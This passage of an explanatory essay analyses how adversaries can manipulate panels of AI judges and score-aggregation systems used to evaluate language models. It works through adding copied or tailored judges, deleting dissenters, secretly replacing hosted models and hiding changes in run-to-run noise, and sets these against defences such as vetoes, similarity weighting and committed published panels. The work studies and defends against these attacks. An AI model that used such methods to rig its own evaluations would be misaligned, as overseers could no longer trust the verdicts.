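The median protects a panel that agrees. On a divided panel it behaves like a majority vote, and one replacement can be enough.

### Inflated reports and a narrower confidence interval

Agreement can also make a corrupted result look precise. In *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which many evaluators run the same benchmark and report the scores. These evaluators are people or organisations, not necessarily AI judges, but the system also has to combine reports from sources that may be copies of one another. It discards reports that are far from the median relative to the median absolute deviation (their median distance from it), and combines the rest into one score.

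The researchers took 100 scores for the model InternLM3-8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and replaced between 10 and 50 of them with the same inflated number. Ten false scores raised the combined score from 71.90 to 72.70, which put the model ahead of Qwen2.5-7B at 72.46. With 50 false scores, the filter kept all of them and only ten of the 50 honest scores.

The confidence interval narrowed as the score moved further from its original value, because the interval measures how much the reports vary and the false reports were identical. This probably also explains why the filter discarded so many honest reports. When half the reports are identical, the median absolute deviation shrinks, and ordinary honest scores look like outliers. On a panel that anyone can join, an unusually narrow interval may be a reason to look for copied reports.

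The system also requires evaluators to stake tokens and to commit to their scores before they see anyone else's. Yang and colleagues point out that evaluators can arrange false reports in advance and still satisfy the submission rules.

### Rules that ignore duplicates

An organiser could avoid the problem of copies entirely with a voting rule under which a duplicate ballot never changes the result. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study two properties that together have this effect:

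- Under false-name-proofness, no voter ever gets a result they prefer by casting their ballot more than once.
- Under participation, no voter ever gets a result they prefer by staying away.

To prove this, suppose option x wins, and y wins after somebody adds a duplicate of one judge's ballot. False-name-proofness means the judge can't gain from adding the duplicate, so the ballot must rank x at least as high as y. If the duplicate is instead treated as a separate judge's ballot, participation means that judge can't gain by staying away, so the same ballot must rank y at least as high as x. If ballots contain no ties, x and y must be the same option.

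Repeating the argument removes every duplicate ballot. The result then depends only on which ballots appear, not on how many judges cast each one, so an 8 to 1 vote for pass has the same result as an 8 to 1 vote for fail.

This leaves a pass-or-fail panel with three options, provided that a unanimous vote always decides the verdict. When the judges disagree, one vote to pass can be enough, one vote to fail can be enough, or the panel can draw lots.

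A similar result holds for panels that can accept any number of answers. Fioravanti and Massó (2024), in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, assume that judges have separable preferences, meaning that whether a judge wants an answer accepted doesn't depend on which other answers the panel accepts. They study false-name-proof rules that never reward an untruthful vote and can produce every possible set of accepted answers. Under every such rule, an answer needs either one vote or every judge's vote to be accepted.

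More rules become possible if the organiser no longer insists on truthful voting. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a rule that counts each distinct ballot once and accepts an answer if it appears on more than half of them. Suppose five judges accept only x, one accepts only y, and one accepts y and z. Since y appears on two of the three distinct ballots, the panel accepts y and rejects x, even though five of the seven judges accepted x.

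Adding slightly different judges can change this result, even though adding exact copies can't. If an adversary adds one judge who accepts x and y and another who accepts x and z, then x appears on three of five distinct ballots and the panel accepts it. Many papers therefore use a stronger definition of false-name-proofness, which requires that a voter can't gain from extra ballots even if they differ from the original.

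Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that, even under the weaker definition, any rule with both properties must ignore the voters' names. If voters may rank the options in any order, no such rule can also treat all options alike unless it uses chance. Suppose one judge votes "pass" and another votes "fail". If the rule treats the options alike, swapping the two words on the ballots should reverse the result. But the swap only exchanges the judges' ballots, so a rule that ignores names should give the same result as before.

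Their main impossibility theorem concerns panels that choose a set of answers when preferences need not be separable. For example, a judge picking training examples might want either of two nearly identical answers but not both. With such preferences allowed, no rule that uses only each judge's favourite set, treats all answers alike and allows every set of answers to win can satisfy both false-name-proofness and participation. They also prove that adding even one non-separable preference to the separable ones makes some otherwise suitable rule violate participation.

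### Lotteries

A rule that resists added judges can treat options alike if it uses chance, but it then makes little use of the judges' preferences. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified every rule that treats options alike and satisfies participation and the stronger form of false-name-proofness. With some fixed probability, which may be zero, such a rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that every judge prefers. If the judges disagree about the pair, it flips a coin.

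Suppose eight judges rank three answers a, b, c and a ninth ranks them c, a, b. Even if the fixed probability is zero, a wins only half the time, c wins a third of the time and b a sixth. If the ninth judge ranks them as the others do, a still wins only two thirds of the time, because the draw leaves it out in the remaining third.

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, asked whether a small cost for each extra vote would help. They considered two options, A and B, and let c be the cost of an extra vote as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If A has at least as many votes as B and B has at least one, their best rule picks A with probability

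min(1, ½ + c(x_A − x_B))

where x_A and x_B are the numbers of votes. One more vote raises a side's chance by at most c, so it never gains more than it costs. If c is 0.15, a vote of 5 to 2 gives A a 95% chance. As the number of voters grows, the rule almost always picks the majority's choice, because close results become rare.

AI judges are too cheap for this rule to work unless a stake or an entry fee raises the cost c of adding a judge. At the prices Verga and colleagues reported, one judge could read a thousand-token answer for about 0.04 cents. If the verdict is worth a dollar to the adversary, c is about 0.0004. The majority in an 8 to 1 vote then has a 50.3% chance of winning, and it would need a lead of about 1,200 votes to be certain of winning.

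The rule is also designed for voters who act alone. When several voters share the cost of extra votes, the organiser needs a rule that is much less responsive to the votes. Wagman and Conitzer show that if c is 0.1 and each option has between one third and two thirds support, the best such rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

Their model also gives every voter one free vote, which an adversary outside the panel can exploit. If all nine judges on a panel vote fail, the item has no chance of passing. With c at 0.0004, adding one judge who votes pass raises that chance to 49.7%.

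### What a veto costs

For most organisers, the practical duplicate-proof rule is a veto, under which an item passes only if every judge votes pass. Adding judges then cannot turn a fail into a pass, whether the new judges are copies of existing ones or designed for the purpose.

As with any unanimity rule, though, adding one judge built to always vote fail blocks every item. Deleting judges also becomes more effective when only one judge dissents. If the panel votes 8 to 1 for pass, removing the dissenter lets the item through. The theorems don't cover this, because participation concerns a voter's own decision to stay away, not an outsider's decision to remove that voter.

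On Kohli's nine-judge panel, a rule that required unanimity would have produced no label for the 681 items on which the judges disagreed. For 178 of those items, an adversary could have made the panel unanimous by removing the one judge who dissented.

### Discounting similar judges

An organiser can give similar judges less weight, rather than ignoring copies or counting each one in full. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) developed such weights for social media feeds, where one campaign can post thousands of variations of a message. The method works for any collection of items with a measure of distance between them, so it could also apply to judges. An earlier paper, *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), introduced a version for points in Euclidean space, with combining benchmarks as its application.

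The organiser first chooses a distance α beyond which two judges count as unrelated. In its simplest form, the method then works as follows:

1. Take a radius r between 0 and α, and link every two judges whose distance is at most r.
2. Put linked judges in the same group if they have the same links to everyone else.
3. Give every group the same total weight, and divide it equally within the group.
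4. Repeat this for all radii up to α and average the weights.

Suppose nine unrelated judges vote 6 to 3 for fail. Each judge has a ninth of the weight, so the pass votes carry a third in total. If an adversary adds exact copies of a judge who voted pass, that judge and the copies share the original ninth, and the pass votes still carry a third. Under a simple majority, four copies would reverse the verdict.

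Now suppose the adversary varies the copies slightly, so that each lies 0.1α from the others and from the original. For a tenth of the radii, they all count as separate judges, and a large number of them would hold nearly all the weight. For the other nine tenths, they count as one judge with a third of the weight. The weight for pass therefore stays below 0.1 + 0.9/3, or 40%, however many copies the adversary adds. To reverse the verdict, the adversary would have to place the copies more than α/4 apart.

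Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind, which depends on how far apart the copies are but not on their number. This limit is much looser than the figure in the example. For nine unrelated judges, it gives a guarantee only if every copy is within a distance of about 0.5% of α from the original. The weights can be computed in polynomial time.

The method requires the organiser to choose a measure of distance between judges, which is difficult for a panel. If distance depends only on the current vote, all judges who vote pass count as identical, and so do all who vote fail. Each side then gets half the weight, so the organiser again has a rule that ignores how many judges voted each way. A useful distance has to draw on other information, such as the judges' earlier votes or their written reasons.

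An adversary can then copy opponents instead of supporters. Suppose they take four judges who voted fail and add a near-identical twin of each that votes pass on this item. The same model with one extra line in its prompt might be enough. Each twin takes half of its original's weight, so pass gains 4/18 and reaches 5/9. Changing the verdict this way takes four added judges, as it would under a simple majority.

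Honest judges can also lose weight for being similar. If the six judges who voted fail all reason alike, they may be counted as a single group, leaving three unrelated judges who voted pass with three quarters of the weight. This improves the verdict if the six made the same mistake, but not if they agree because the answer is plainly bad.

### Tracking where evidence came from

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that an organiser who sees only the reports cannot tell these two cases apart. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many. Bara treats a report as a Sybil if it adds no information about the truth to the reports already received, even if it comes from a different model and uses different words.

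The proof compares two situations. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and a judge is right with probability p. Two judges both say it is true. If the second is a copy of the first, the chance that the statement is true is p. If they judged independently, it is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

When p is 0.7, these chances are 70% and 84.5%. The organiser sees the same two reports in both situations, so must give the same answer in both. The best compromise, about 77%, is wrong by roughly seven percentage points either way. This error remains even though the organiser is assumed to know the judges' accuracy.

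Bara then measured the effect of increasing the number of reports, using more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue from figures in the text. A program combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated an interval that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The interval contained it 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo, because the interval had shrunk much faster than the error.

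The problem disappeared when each report was based on separate evidence. The interval contained the truth 40.0% of the time with 16 reports on one memo, and 92.7% of the time with 16 reports on 16 different memos. In the second case, a method that was given the source memo of each report also reached 92.7%.

When several reports came from a single memo, the source-aware method's figure fell as low as 85.0%, because the model tended to repeat its own reading errors, which had a correlation of 0.719 across repeated readings. After Bara allowed for this correlation, the figure stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%. With the variances Bara measured, even an unlimited number of readings of one memo would be worth only about 1.23 readings of separate memos.

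Another experiment tested whether similar wording reveals a shared source. Each set of four reports came from either one memo or four. A program then rewrote the explanations in similar or different styles, without changing the estimates, and a standard method grouped the reports by how similar their text was. Changing the style changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while using four memos instead of one changed it by only 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

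Adjusting the method didn't solve this. A strict similarity threshold separates reports that share a memo, while a loose one merges reports that don't share one. At every threshold, at least one of these error rates was 84.6% or higher. Bara chose the writing styles to create this conflict, and the study used one small model and one kind of document, so ordinary reports may be easier to sort. The study still shows that an adversary who controls the wording can make a text-based filter group reports wrongly.

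The judges on an AI panel usually all read the same answer, so they differ mainly in their models, prompts and any reference material. An organiser who runs the judges can record all of these. One simple policy would give each model a single vote, cast by the first judge that uses it. Dividing that vote among all judges that use the model would let the adversary's twins influence the verdict again.

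An organiser who doesn't run the judges has to rely on what their operators report. Bara notes that participants gain influence by hiding a shared source, and that nobody has yet designed a complete system in which they benefit from being honest about their sources. Separate records also don't prove that judges are independent, because two models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

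### One panel under four rules

The table applies these rules to nine unrelated judges, each running a different model. In the first three columns of numbers, the panel voted 6 to 3 for fail and the adversary wants a pass. In the last column, the panel voted 9 to 0 for pass and the adversary wants to block the pass. A tie does not count as a pass.

| Rule | Exact copies needed | Made-to-order judges needed | Deletions needed | Made-to-order judges needed to block a 9–0 pass |
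|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Any judge can veto a pass | impossible | impossible | 6 | 1 |
| Similar judges share weight | impossible | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| One vote per model | impossible | 4, on new models | 4 | 9, on new models |

Sharing weight and counting models both prevent an adversary from gaining by adding exact copies, without creating a veto. Neither protects against deleting judges, and an adversary who can make judges to order needs no more of them than under a simple majority. Finding four suitable new models may still be much harder than running one model four times. An adversary who must use existing models unchanged also faces the limits of a fixed pool, including the chance that no available model votes the way the adversary needs.

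### A fixed and published panel

The simplest defence is to fix the panel and publish its members before any judge votes. Nobody can then add or delete a judge, or divide the panel into groups, without visibly breaking the announced rules. The announcement has to cover each judge's model version, prompt and settings, the number of runs, the voting rule, and the treatment of ties and of judges that fail to answer, because somebody could decide anything left open after seeing the votes.

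Replacing a judge is still possible because it keeps the number of seats the same, and one replacement can change the verdict on a close vote. A judge with a different name would not match the published list, but a judge can also change while keeping its name. Bara points out that companies that host models can change a model's weights without notice and keep the same name. Editing a judge's prompt also changes the judge without changing its name.

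Models with downloadable weights make this easier to prevent. The organiser can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights or the prompt. Outsiders who download the same files can then run the same judge. With a hosted model, they have to trust the company hosting it as well as the organiser.

A fixed panel also does not protect against an organiser who chose its members to favour one side. Before publishing the list, the organiser could have tested thousands of possible panels on similar items and kept the one most favourable to their own model. One remedy is to publish a pool of eligible judges, then draw the panel by public lottery. The organiser must close the pool before the draw, or an adversary can fill it with copies of a judge.

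Publishing the members creates another risk, because developers can tailor their answers to known judges. An organiser can avoid this by borrowing the commitment scheme that Yang and colleagues use for scores. Before answers arrive, the organiser adds a long random number to the list of judges and publishes a hash of the result. After the panel has voted, the organiser reveals the list and the number, and anyone can check that they match the hash. Without the random number, a developer could hash every plausible panel and find the one that matches.

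The rules must also cover outages, since an outage can remove a judge. A reserve list in a fixed order keeps the panel the same size, but each outage then replaces one judge with another, and an adversary who knows the list can work out whether that replacement would help.

Outsiders can check for secret replacements by rerunning the published judges, but how well this works depends on how consistent the judges are. At the rate Ayyagari measured for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark, rerunning 1,000 items should produce about one difference, so 20 would be suspicious. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 to 100 differences would be normal, so an adversary who replaced that judge on only a few decisive items could hide the changes among the normal differences.
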